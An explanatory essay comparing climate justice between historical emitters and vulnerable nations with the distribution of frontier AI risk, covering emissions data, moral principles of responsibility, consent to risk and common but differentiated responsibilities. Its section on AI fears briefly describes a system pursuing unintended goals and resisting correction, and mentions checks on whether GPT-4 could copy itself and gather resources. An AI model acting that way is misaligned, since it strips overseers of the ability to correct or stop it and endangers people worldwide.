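# Climate justice between historical emitters and vulnerable nations as a template for AI risk

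## Who creates the danger, who bears it and who gains

Climate justice is a set of claims about fairness in the response to climate change. A small number of rich countries, the historical emitters, produced a large share of the greenhouse gases emitted since industrialisation and grew wealthy while doing so. Many poorer countries emitted little, yet heat, drought and rising seas threaten them more. Governments and scholars have argued from this imbalance that the historical emitters owe the others deeper emissions cuts, help with protection, and money for harm already done. These claims have been part of the United Nations climate negotiations for more than thirty years.

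Some writers see the same pattern in artificial intelligence. A few firms in a few countries build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. If one of those systems caused a global disaster, the victims would include people whose governments had no say in its design. If the pattern is the same, the principles, laws and funds that climate diplomacy produced might also work for AI. Whether it is the same depends first on who creates each danger, who bears it and who profits from it.

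### A cost that crosses a border

Economists use the word externality for a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. Suppose a paper mill a few miles upstream of a border empties its waste into the river because cleaning it would be expensive. The owners keep the savings, the customers get cheap paper and the government collects tax, while fishing villages across the border lose their catch. If the villagers lived in the same country as the mill, they could sue it or vote for a government that would tax it. Across a border, both are much harder, and the government that could stop the mill has little reason to.

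Greenhouse gases work in a similar way, except that every country is both upstream and downstream, and the pollution lasts much longer. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years, so a country's contribution to warming depends on everything it has emitted, not just this year's output. *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026), a working paper from the Center for Global Development, a research institute, is the newest comparison of the historical record. It compares the major emissions datasets from 1850 to 2024, and the ranges below reflect the differences between them.

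| Country or group | Share of all greenhouse gases, including land clearing | Share of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry only |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18–20% | 24% |
| China | 13–15% | 16% |
| European Union | 12–13% | 17% |
| Russia | 5–7% | 7% |
| India | 5% | 4% |
| Least developed countries | 3.5–5.5% | 0.5% |
| Small island developing states | 0.4–0.7% | 0.4–0.5% |
| All developed countries | 49–51% | 62% |

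"Developed" here means the 42 countries that the UN climate treaty lists as industrialised. The 23 of them with a formal duty to provide climate finance have caused 36–39% of emissions, but nearly all the colleagues and contacts Beynon polled, some of them climate negotiators, guessed at least 60%. Counting from 1990 instead of 1850 lowers the share of all 42 countries to the same 36–39%, because emissions fell in most of them while China and other emerging economies grew.

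Other ways of counting give developed countries a much larger share. Beynon and colleagues discuss a calculation by Jason Hickel that gives every person an equal right to a safe quantity of carbon dioxide and counts only what each country emitted beyond its allowance. By that method, developed countries account for 90% of the excess. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, which is a share of emissions rather than of the excess. The disagreement is about whether a country is responsible for every tonne it emitted or only for the tonnes above a fair allowance, and data can't settle that.

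The United States has 4% of the world's people but has emitted over a fifth of the carbon dioxide released since 1850. *World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026), an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, puts its total at 542 billion tonnes, out of 2,651 billion worldwide. The US total exceeds that of the 133 lowest-emitting countries combined, which have over three billion inhabitants. For an even chance of holding warming below 1.5°C, humanity can emit about 150 billion tonnes more, according to *Global carbon budget* (CSIRO, 2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency. That is less than a third of what the United States has already emitted, and at the current global rate it would be used up in under four years.

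None of these choices of method makes much difference to the figures for the small island states, the low-lying and island countries that negotiate on climate together, mainly through the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). The UN category that largely overlaps with them stays below 1% on every measure in the table. Although the case that "developed countries caused climate change" is weaker than popular accounts suggest, the claim that Vanuatu did not cause it is about as secure as any in the subject.

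The harm also falls unevenly. Jones (2023) collects the evidence in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, a chapter in a book on the study of existential risk. Over the past fifty years, warming has probably widened economic inequality between countries by about 25%, because it raised growth in cool countries and lowered it in warm ones. So some historical emitters may have gained from the warming itself as well as from the fuel. In a 2019 index of disaster risk, the five most endangered countries were Vanuatu, Antigua and Barbuda, Tonga, the Solomon Islands and Guyana, all members of AOSIS. Poor countries also have less money for sea walls and rebuilding. Many have to borrow after a storm, and repaying the debt leaves less money for protection against the next one. Here, a vulnerable country is one that contributed little to a danger, is badly exposed to it and has few means to protect itself.

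Counting emissions by country obscures the differences between rich and poor people. Jones also reports that the richest tenth of humanity produced 52% of carbon emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the poorest half 7%. The richest tenth includes people on every continent. Citizens of North America and the EU produced about half of its emissions, and citizens of China and India a fifth. But negotiations take place between states, and climate justice claims have mostly been made between states too.

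### What people fear from AI

Most climate harm is visible and measured. An AI catastrophe, meaning global harm from AI up to and including human extinction, has not happened, and people fear several forms of it.

Misuse is the most familiar danger. A person or group with bad intentions uses a capable system to do damage they otherwise could not, such as designing a virus or attacking power grids and hospitals through their computers. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but people trust a system with something important and it fails in a way they did not foresee. Loss of human control, the most disputed possibility, occurs when a system pursues goals its makers did not mean to give it and is capable enough to resist correction. Jones traces this group of fears through two decades of work on global catastrophic risk, in which researchers often sort the causes of disaster into "error" and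 "terror". A superintelligence with badly specified goals falls under error, but it differs from an ordinary accident in a way that matters for policy, because people may not get the chance to switch the system off and try again.

The error-and-terror scheme focuses on the individual who makes the mistake or commits the crime. A justice argument traces responsibility further back, to the firm that built the system, the investors who funded it and the government that allowed it. A terrorist who uses an AI model to make a pathogen is plainly to blame, but there is also the question of whether the country that hosts the model's developer is answerable. Climate law has had to deal with this sort of question, which the categories of error and terror leave no room for.

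In the worst scenarios, an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including the developers and their neighbours, whereas historical emitters can expect to suffer less from climate change than others. A developer country (one where firms build frontier AI and whose law governs those firms) therefore has a stronger selfish reason for caution than the United States ever had over coal. The externality remains, though, because a government that weighed only its own citizens would ignore the risk to people elsewhere. If a disaster threatened all people equally, about 96% of those at risk would live outside the United States.

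Smaller catastrophes would probably harm some countries more than others. Jones cites work that breaks risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. An engineered epidemic is the same hazard everywhere, but a country with few hospitals and no vaccine industry would lose more people to it. This is a reasonable inference from other disasters, but it isn't yet a finding about AI, and the comparison with climate is weaker here than its supporters tend to admit.

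### Who builds frontier AI

The figures on who creates the danger are far more lopsided for AI than for climate. As of August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. The specialised chips that train and run the models are also concentrated in these two countries. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate, from October 2026, is based on customs records and includes the chips China makes for itself.

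Ownership is equally concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that estimate leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI suggested in April 2026 that smuggled chips might make up a third of China's total. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The same survey notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so a country can be indispensable to AI without developing frontier models.

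Computing power is not a very good measure of danger. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, so shares of cumulative emissions are a meaningful measure of contributions to warming. AI has no equivalent unit. Most AI chips are used for harmless work, and a modest cluster run carelessly could matter more than a huge one under good supervision. Computing power indicates who is able to build a dangerous system, but a scheme that divided duties by shares of computing would rest on a much rougher proxy than a climate scheme based on cumulative emissions.

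### Do other countries gain little?

The climate argument is about who gained as well as who caused the damage and who suffers from it, because the countries that caused it also got rich from it. The equivalent claim about AI is that a few countries take the profits while the rest share the risk.

AI revenue is concentrated in the United States. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that by August 2026 two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were together earning at a rate of $105 billion a year. It also quotes an outside estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. The combined figure is approximate because the two companies account for revenue differently, and Anthropic's method makes its revenue look larger in comparison, but correcting for this would not change where the revenue is concentrated. China's six leading AI firms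 earn about a tenth as much as the two American companies, according to Epoch AI, and You and Bye found that every other company devoted to building models, including France's Mistral, earned less than $1 billion a year.

Poorer countries do contribute to the AI industry, but on poor terms. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, describe a supply chain in which low- and middle-income countries provide minerals and labour, and the work is often badly paid and sometimes traumatic. They add that the European Union, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China write AI rules that other countries will in practice have to live with, despite having had little or no part in drafting them. Sahebi and Formosa acknowledge that much of the extraction they describe is common to other industries. They also see a "very real risk" that poor countries will miss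 out on AI's benefits, though figures on actual use are a better test of that claim.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) ranks economies by the share of working-age people who use generative AI. The United States comes 21st, at 31.3%, behind Qatar, South Korea and Hungary. A rich country with no frontier developer of its own can still benefit greatly from models built elsewhere. Richer regions use AI more than poorer ones, but the gap is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives 27.5% for the Global North and 15.4% for the Global South.

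That ratio of less than two to one probably understates the gap between North and South. Microsoft counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, so a student who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day. The estimates also start from data on Microsoft's own products, with adjustments for countries where people use other devices. The gap is also growing. An earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, found that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI, which are electricity, an internet connection and a computing device. In some of the least developed countries, fewer than one person in ten used AI. Use was also lower where people mainly speak languages with little digital text, as in Malawi and Laos, even after allowing for income and internet access.

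But access is cheap for people who have a phone and an internet connection, because the leading companies offer free versions of their chatbots. A user in Nairobi benefits from one while adding little to any company's revenue, so revenue figures understate what people outside the United States gain. Costs also fall as developers learn to do more with smaller models. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly ninety times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Fewer parameters generally mean less computing for each answer, and so a lower price.

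Models that anyone can download and run without the developer's permission are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 finding that the best downloadable model for cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. A university or ministry in a poor country can adapt such a model to its own language and needs if it can find the chips to run it on. But criminals can adapt it too, and the same cybersecurity skills serve both defence and attack. The countries that gain most from free downloads may be the least able to defend themselves against attacks that use these models.

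The claim that these countries "gain little" from AI is right about profits, computing power and influence over the rules. It is exaggerated when applied to the use of AI, and wrong for countries like Qatar. It is most accurate for people without electricity or an internet connection, who get almost nothing from AI but would still be exposed to an engineered epidemic. The climate version of the claim needs a similar qualification, because vaccines, fertiliser and cheap manufactured goods from fossil-fuelled economies have reached nearly every country. In both cases, the fair complaint is that some countries gain much less than others and had no say in the risk they run.

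### Where the comparison comes from

*Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022), an early attempt to apply climate principles to AI, proposed reviving "common but differentiated responsibilities" for the area where AI and climate policy meet. Under this principle, all states must act on a shared problem but some must do more. Ray worried about the carbon footprint of data centres, the concentration of AI's benefits in a few privileged countries, and the prospect of developing countries being locked into rules made by others, rather than about catastrophe.

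The link to catastrophic risk comes more from Jones, who argues that writers on global catastrophic risk tend to treat climate change as a commons problem, in which many people each do a little damage to something they share. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, attributes it to small effects "from the choices of everyone in the world". Jones objects that such descriptions leave out how unequal the contributions and the harms are, without disputing that individual emissions add up.

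The omission matters because it changes which solutions look fair. Say a shared pasture has a hundred cows on it, which is too many. If ten herders own ten cows each, a rule that everyone removes two is fair and it works. If one herder owns eighty-two cows and the other nine own two each, the same rule still removes twenty cows, but it leaves the nine with nothing and the big herder with eighty. The nine will refuse, and it would be odd to call that a failure to cooperate.

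Jones argues, roughly, that many rich governments, most prominently the American one, treated equity as an obstacle in climate negotiations. They pressed every country to cut emissions without offering poorer ones money or technology, and the poorer ones rejected this as incompatible with their development. In this account, thirty years of disagreement followed. Jones concludes that diplomats have a chance to address fairness from the start when negotiating over dangers they have only begun to discuss, and so avoid another deadlock.

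Jones's argument is persuasive as a warning but incomplete as an explanation of the deadlock, because Jones does not try to separate the effect of unfair offers from that of other obstacles, such as the cost of giving up coal and coal companies' political influence. Appeals to equity can also shelter large emitters. Beynon and colleagues found that nine big economies on the developing side of the treaty's dividing line, including China and India, account for 30% of all emissions since 1850, while more than a hundred poorer or smaller countries account for about 15%, so a deal that treated all developing countries as equally blameless would also have had problems.

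Jones lists AI, alongside nuclear weapons, biological risks and volcanoes, as a field where research on justice is still needed, but does not claim that AI has the same structure as climate change. Later proposals have filled in the details of the comparison, which the table sets out. Several entries in the right-hand column describe things that do not yet exist.

| In climate justice | Proposed counterpart for AI |
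|---|---|
| Historical emitter | Developer country, together with the firms it hosts |
| Cumulative greenhouse gas emissions | Building and releasing frontier AI, with computing power as a rough measure |
| Vulnerable country | Country with no frontier developer, little influence over the rules and weak defences |
| Rising seas, heat, drought and storms | AI catastrophe through misuse, accident or loss of human control |
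| Wealth from fossil-fuelled growth | Revenue, computing power and control of the technology |
| Common but differentiated responsibilities | Heavier safety duties for developer countries |
| Legal duty not to harm other states | Duty to supervise AI firms whose systems could do harm abroad |
| Loss and damage fund | International fund for victims of AI harm |
| Small island states negotiating together | Coalition of countries that bear the risk without building the systems |

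## The moral case that those who cause a danger owe something to those who bear it

The unequal record of emissions creates a debt only if a moral principle connects the two. According to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, climate ethicists have largely settled on three such principles: the people who caused the problem should pay for it, or those who benefited from it should, or those who can best afford to should. Under all three, the same rich countries would pay most of the bill for climate change, so diplomats can often avoid choosing between the principles, but the choice matters more for AI.

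### Three grounds for sending the bill

In 1999 the philosopher Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality*, started from a rule that parents everywhere teach their children, which is to clean up their own mess. Leaving it for others imposes an externality on them. As premises and a conclusion, the argument goes like this:

1. A party that gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should carry extra burdens in future, at least large enough to restore equality.
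2. Industrialised countries grew rich through activities that damaged the atmosphere for everyone, and the other countries never agreed to it.
3. So industrialised countries should carry extra burdens in dealing with the damage.

Shue uses "polluter pays" only for a weaker rule, that prices must include the cost of pollution from now on. In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, the political theorist Caney (2005) uses the term for past pollution as well, as is now usual in climate debates.

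Neumayer (2000), in *In defense of historical accountability for greenhouse gas emissions*, worked out how large the debt would be. For each past year, Neumayer takes the part of a country's emissions that is still in the air and subtracts the amount that would be there if everyone in the world had emitted equally:

*historical emission debt = sum over past years of (the country's remaining emissions − its share of world population × the world's remaining emissions)*

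Suppose 10 billion tonnes of one year's emissions are still in the atmosphere. A country with 5% of the world's people has an equal share of 500 million tonnes. If it emitted 2 billion of those tonnes, that year adds 1.5 billion to its debt. Countries that emitted less than their share are creditors, and all the debts and credits add up to zero. Neumayer would then give every person an equal right to future emissions and deduct each country's debt from its share in yearly instalments. Debtors would want many small instalments, because their debt shrinks as some of the gas leaves the atmosphere.

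The argument from benefit charges people for gains they did nothing to bring about. In Caney's formulation it runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who is better off because of a policy that others pursued, where the policy also harmed third parties, should either refrain from that policy or help to repair the harm.
2. People in industrialised countries are better off because earlier generations burned fossil fuels, and the emissions harm people elsewhere.
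3. So people in industrialised countries owe emissions cuts or help, even for what happened before their birth.

Shue compares a child born in Belgium in 1975 with one born in Bangladesh that year. The Belgian child could expect better medical care, food, schooling and income, largely because Belgium had industrialised. Neumayer cites a study of eleven world regions in which contributions to the rise in carbon dioxide accounted for two-thirds of the variation in income per person. A correlation across eleven regions is weak evidence of cause, but few people would argue that coal contributed nothing to Belgium's wealth. Caney argues that charging people because they benefited from past emissions abandons the polluter-pays principle, although supporters often present it as an extension, because it would charge someone who had never polluted.

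The third ground does not depend on history:

1. When several parties must all contribute to a shared task, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most.
2. Limiting climate change and protecting people from it is such a task, and rich countries have the most resources.
3. So rich countries should contribute the most, whoever caused the problem.

Shue defends the first premise with a case in which three people earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year and each must give up a third. The equal rate looks unfair because it leaves the poorest person with $600, and that person needs $750 to survive. Shue adds that people without necessities should not have to contribute to cooperation at all. Requiring them to would be like asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help mend the roof of someone who has not promised him any food.

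Caney bases the duty to pay on both causing harm and being able to pay. People who have exceeded a fair quota of emissions since 1990 should pay for the excess. The most advantaged should cover the harm from emitters who are dead, could not have known they were causing it, or refuse to pay, and should also build institutions that make refusal harder. This second duty falls on advantaged people rather than countries, so it would apply to a millionaire in Mumbai but not to a poor family in Ohio.

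### Ignorance, death and a different history

A factory owner in 1880 had no idea that coal smoke would warm the planet. Shue argues that this ignorance excuses the owner from punishment, such as double or triple damages, but not from paying for the damage itself. Saying "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" treats the other person as a servant. Neumayer adds that courts commonly hold people liable for harm they did not foresee, and that the aim is to share the atmosphere equally rather than to assign blame. Caney objects that if punishing the ignorant is unfair, sending them a ruinous bill seems unfair too, and that Shue considers only the victim's side.

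Caney is right that the emitter's interests matter, but somebody has to bear the cost, and the victims were just as ignorant of the danger and benefited less. That is a good reason to charge the factory owner, but because it relies on the owner's profits, it depends partly on the argument that those who benefit should pay.

The dispute matters less for recent emissions. Caney follows the philosopher Peter Singer in holding that ignorance is no excuse after 1990, when the UN's climate science panel published its first report, while Neumayer prefers the mid-1980s. *Why Historical Emissions Should Count* (Meyer 2013) lists other candidates, including 1896, when Svante Arrhenius published the first scientific text on the greenhouse effect, and 1995, when the panel published its second report. Meyer also suggests that knowledge could be treated as a matter of degree, which seems more realistic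 than any single date.

By a rough sum of yearly emissions, somewhat more than half of all fossil-fuel carbon dioxide since 1850 was emitted from 1990 onwards, so ignorance excuses less than half of it. Counting only emissions since 1990 removes that excuse, but it also reduces what historical emitters owe, since developed countries' share is smaller from that date, as Beynon and colleagues found.

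Most of the early emitters are also dead. Eric Posner and David Weisbach, law professors at the University of Chicago, emphasized this in *Climate Change Justice* (2010). Meyer repeats their figures for the United States, where more than half of past emissions came before 1975 and more than half of the population was born after that year. As *Global Warming and Social Justice* (Posner and Sunstein, 2008) points out, many living Americans are immigrants or the children of immigrants, so their ancestors may have emitted very little.

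One answer is that the debtor is the country, which still exists. The United States repays bonds issued by politicians who died long ago, and few people think new citizens should be exempt from the taxes that pay for this. Caney thinks such reasoning is unfair to individuals. He imagines two families, one of which sent a son to Eton several generations ago, and argues that it would be bizarre to give that son's descendant a worse education today to even things out between the families. The example is persuasive partly because the descendant has inherited nothing from Eton. If he had inherited an estate with unpaid debts, most people would expect the estate to pay its creditors before he received anything, and a rich country looks more like that estate. This answer therefore also depends on what living people have received.

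A stranger objection comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Who exists depends on exactly when their parents conceived them, and a change as large as industrialisation altered when nearly everyone's ancestors met and had children. If Europe had never burned coal, different people would be alive now. A Bangladeshi farmer whose fields have flooded therefore can't complain that he would have been better off without the coal, because without it he would not exist. Caney applies the same reasoning to the beneficiaries. A Belgian would not have been poorer without industry, because she would never have been born.

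Meyer answers both halves of the problem. Emissions can harm the farmer by pushing him below a decent minimum, even if he would not have existed without them. The Belgian does benefit, in a sense that matters, from growing up in an industrial society, because she would have been worse off if someone had moved her to a slum in a poor country just after her birth. Both answers seem right. Meyer draws the fairly modest conclusion that rich countries should make most of their payments to even out undeserved advantages and losses, and only a smaller part as compensation for wrongdoing. The non-identity problem also matters little for recent emissions, because more than half of the fossil carbon dioxide entered the air during the lifetime of a fifty-year-old farmer.

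### Need or history

Posner and Weisbach want a climate treaty and far more redistribution than any government proposes, but they want to keep the two separate. Posner and Sunstein give the main reasons. Emissions cuts help poor people in the future, who will probably be richer than poor people today. A government given cash could spend it on schools or AIDS prevention if it considered those more important. Cuts are also a clumsy way to help the poor, because they protect rich people in hot countries and raise energy bills for poor people in cold ones. In one estimate they use, warming of 2.5°C would cost India almost 5% of its national income, while Russia would gain slightly.

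In *Climate Justice*, a review of the book, Farber (2012) replies that the large cash transfers are imaginary. Posner and Weisbach admit that aid is hard to deliver well, and they name no programme to replace climate help. The transfers would be a better policy than climate help, but nobody is going to adopt them, so they are a poor reason to reject help that somebody might provide.

A simpler reply is that another person's need can be a reason to be generous, but it doesn't cancel a debt. A driver who dents a neighbour's car owes the neighbour a repair even if a poorer family across the street could make better use of the money. Posner and Weisbach would have to show that there is no debt, so their argument depends heavily on the objections about ignorance and death.

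In a later article, *International Paretianism*, Posner and Weisbach rest more of their case on what governments will accept. They argue that a treaty is feasible only if every state that joins expects to be better off by its own judgment, and they present this as a practical limit rather than a moral principle. Neumayer cites figures that show the difficulty. A 16.5% cut in global emissions would cost developed countries about $119 billion if each kept its existing share of emissions and $914 billion if every person had an equal right to emit, even before any deduction for past emissions. Neumayer argues, correctly, that political impossibility does not make a principle wrong, but a vulnerable country still needs a treaty that other states will sign.

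### The same grounds applied to AI

The excuse of ignorance is much weaker for AI. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25%. In May of that year, both men and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) collects these warnings to show that the leading developers cannot say they were unaware. Governments heard the same warnings, so developer countries cannot easily claim ignorance either.

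AI developers do not know how large the risk is. Some critics think it is close to zero, in which case nobody owes anything for it. But a developer that has warned of the risk can't use that defence without withdrawing its warning.

Another excuse has replaced ignorance: if one company stopped, another would build the same thing. Häggström lists this among AI companies' likely motives, along with each company's belief that it is the safest one to get there first, confidence that it can handle the problem, and ordinary commercial pressure. Häggström argues that these motives explain the companies' behaviour but do not excuse it. Emitters have a similar excuse. Posner and Sunstein doubt that careful driving can be negligent towards people in India when one car's effect on the climate is trivial.

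No frontier developer can say that its contribution to the danger is trivial, but if it had held back, another developer might have made the same contribution. Since nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, Caney holds polluters responsible as a group for the harm they cause together, and divides the cost in proportion to what each one emitted. AI developers who each claim that the others would have gone ahead anyway are describing a group of this kind. They would still need some way to divide the cost, and AI has no unit for measuring each developer's contribution as tonnes measure emissions.

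The other two historical objections barely apply to AI. The people running the leading AI companies and their investors are alive. Most people who would die in a catastrophe in the next decade or two have already been born, so the non-identity problem does not arise for them. It would arise if a system built today caused a disaster in 2150.

Shue's principle concerns burdens that one party has already imposed on another. Nobody has yet suffered an AI catastrophe, so the wrong would have to lie in imposing the risk. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger, but it doesn't fire. Most people would say that he has wronged her, although she is unhurt and will never find out. Someone who thinks that only actual harm can wrong a person has to say that she has no complaint.

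In the revolver example, the neighbour has no medical bill for the man to pay, but he still owes it to her to stop or, if he can't, to do whatever he can to make the gun less likely to fire. Similarly, if developers wrong people by exposing them to risk, they first owe them precaution and protection. Whether they should also pay before anything has gone wrong is a separate question.

Häggström finds a real precedent in the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. A report found this very unlikely but called for more work on the question, and the project went ahead anyway. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know that then. Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4, whose technical report concluded that the model was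 probably unable to copy itself and gather resources on its own but also called for further research.

People impose small risks on each other every time they drive, so the objection can't be to risk itself. Caney makes a related point about pollution, that we can't say someone has polluted too much without knowing how much they were entitled to pollute. Climate negotiators can start from a carbon budget and argue about how to divide it. For AI, the nearest equivalent is what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson's own figure is 2%.

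Häggström puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages and calls for a limit far below that, without giving a figure. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, though Häggström warns that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is a disputed method. Häggström also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

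Like the polluter-pays principle, the argument from benefit needs some adjusting to fit AI. It applies most naturally to the owners of AI companies and the governments that tax them, who already have the money before any disaster. Taken literally, it also covers a student in Nairobi who uses a free chatbot. A sensible version would charge people in proportion to their gains, so the student would owe almost nothing.

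Those free chatbots do weaken one of Shue's replies on behalf of poor countries. When rich countries say that their medicines and machines have helped everyone, Shue answers that poor countries paid for most of these and went into debt to do so. An AI company that gives its product away can claim to have helped people without charging them. Posner and Sunstein argue that such benefits should reduce whatever is owed for the harm. Perhaps a benefit should reduce what is owed to the people who receive it, but it should not reduce what is owed to anyone else.

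The ability-to-pay principle can be applied to AI without adjustment, because it doesn't require that anyone has done wrong or been harmed. But it would charge Norway and Qatar, which are rich but have no frontier developers, on the same terms as the United States. It also treats the problem as mainly one of money, when some of the most useful precautions can't be bought: Norway can fund research and vaccines, but it can't delay the release of an American model.

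The argument about need also applies to AI with some force. A health minister with a malaria ward to run might reasonably prefer cash to protection from AI. Posner and Sunstein allow an exception for climate change if the risk of catastrophe is substantial and falls mostly on people in desperate conditions. This exception fits AI badly, because an extreme AI catastrophe would fall on everyone. But that gives developer countries a selfish reason for caution, which makes Posner and Weisbach's test of feasibility easier to pass, since these countries could sign a safety treaty without accepting that they owed foreigners anything.

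### Who could agree to the risk

Under Shue's principle, it is wrong to impose burdens on people without their consent, so a developer might hope to escape it by getting consent. Häggström's paper starts with an example in which someone asks for consent. You are in the back of a taxi with the two people dearest to you when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. It would save five minutes, but with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you say no.

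Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who was about to decide on the release of GPT-5 when the paper appeared in August 2025. The cases differ in three ways: nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new model, the stakes are vastly larger, and the driver asked his passengers while Altman asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned. Häggström thinks that all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. This is plausible for the unknown odds and the lack of consent. It is less clear for the larger stakes, because the benefits are larger too, and a useful product for millions of people is worth far more than the driver's five minutes. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 without disaster, but that does little to show the risk was acceptable, since the driver's jump over the bridge would also succeed 99 times out of 100.

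In medicine, informed consent means that a doctor explains the operation and the patient can refuse it. Häggström considers extending this standard to technology but, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, finds that it doesn't work. If everyone affected can refuse, one person can stop a railway, and no project that affects many people will ever go ahead. If a majority can overrule them, the objectors have lost the right to opt out, and Hansson would no longer call it informed consent. Posner and Weisbach describe a case that shows the problem with a universal veto. A rule that no one may ever lose would forbid a vaccine that would help thousands of people but slightly injure a few whom nobody can identify in advance and compensate.

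So Häggström asks for collective democratic consent instead. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well, and Häggström says that at present "we have none of this". Fear of extinction is one reason for the demand. Another is that if the companies succeed, their products are likely to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and people are entitled to a say in that too.

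Häggström wants consent from "the population at large", but elections are national. Voters in a country that develops AI can accept a risk for themselves, and perhaps for the minority they outvote, who can campaign to reverse the decision at the next election. They have no right to accept it for foreigners, just as a town that votes to let its paper mill pollute a river can't consent for the villages across the border. Even a well-informed American election would leave out nearly everyone at risk. China has no competitive national elections, so even its own citizens can't give this kind of consent.

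Governments could consent on behalf of their people, as they do when they sign treaties. But if every government must agree, each has a veto, and the railway problem returns with about two hundred potential objectors instead of eight billion. If a majority of governments is enough, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's, and many of the governments voting did not win a fair election. These are serious defects, though international bodies have similar ones. A flawed vote among governments would still give a vulnerable country more say than it has when a company in California makes the decision.

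Developers can reply, without relying on consent, that foreigners are better off with the risk than without it. Aaronson's 2% rests on a similar argument. Humanity already faces other threats to its survival that advanced AI might help remove, so we should compare the total risk with AI to the total risk without it. Benefits such as better medicine might also matter most in the countries that now have the least of them.

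This might be true, and if it is, many people abroad would have good reason to accept the gamble. But that does not entitle a company to accept it for them. Aaronson treats the acceptable level of risk as a matter of individual judgement, and a dying patient who needs a new drug may reasonably accept a much higher risk than a healthy parent. Governments override individuals for the general good, as with compulsory vaccination, but those individuals can vote them out. Few people would let a country release a self-spreading vaccine across its borders because its own scientists had calculated that the neighbours would benefit.

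The reply also compares building AI with never building it, when most of the debate is about how fast to build it. If a few more years of safety work would lower the risk, the loss from waiting is the benefit AI would have brought in those years, including any protection from other dangers. Some of that loss would fall on people in poor countries who might have lived with earlier treatment, so caution chosen in Washington or Beijing would also harm foreigners who had no say in it.

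## Common but differentiated responsibilities: dividing duties between countries

Governments that accept a moral duty to act still have to decide how much each will do. In climate treaties, they divide the work under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), which says that every state must act, but some must do more because of their contribution to the problem or their capacity to deal with it. Governments have never agreed on how to weigh contribution against capacity, and for thirty years negotiators have chosen wording that avoids the question.

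### Rio and the refusal of liability

*Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) compares two versions of the principle that governments adopted in 1992. One is Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement on environment and development, which bases states' differing responsibilities on their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". Principle 7 also relies on capacity, because in it developed countries acknowledge a responsibility that comes both from the pressure their societies put on the environment and from the technology and money they command.

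The UN climate convention, negotiated in parallel, is a binding treaty, and governments were more careful with it. Article 3 refers to "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" and says that developed countries should therefore take the lead, but it doesn't mention contributions. The preamble notes that developed countries produced the largest share of emissions, but according to Rajamani, negotiators deliberately avoided linking that fact to responsibility.

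A rich country can therefore read Article 3 as saying that it should lead because it can afford to, while a poor country can read it as saying that rich countries should pay for their past emissions. In 1992, much the same countries were responsible under both readings. The two readings give different results when a poor country becomes rich, since it can then afford to pay but has emitted very little in the past.

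The United States tried hard to keep the second reading out of the law. During the negotiations on Article 3, it proposed amendments to make the principle a guide rather than a binding rule, and to limit it to the convention so that it could not become part of customary law (the rules that bind states through their general practice). At Rio, it also stated for the record that it rejected any interpretation of Principle 7 that implied an international obligation or liability. Other rich states were just as wary. Rajamani finds only one reference to "historical responsibility" in all the decisions taken under the climate treaties. It dates from the 2010 Cancún conference, where the Mexican hosts drafted the final text themselves and presented it in the last hours as a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

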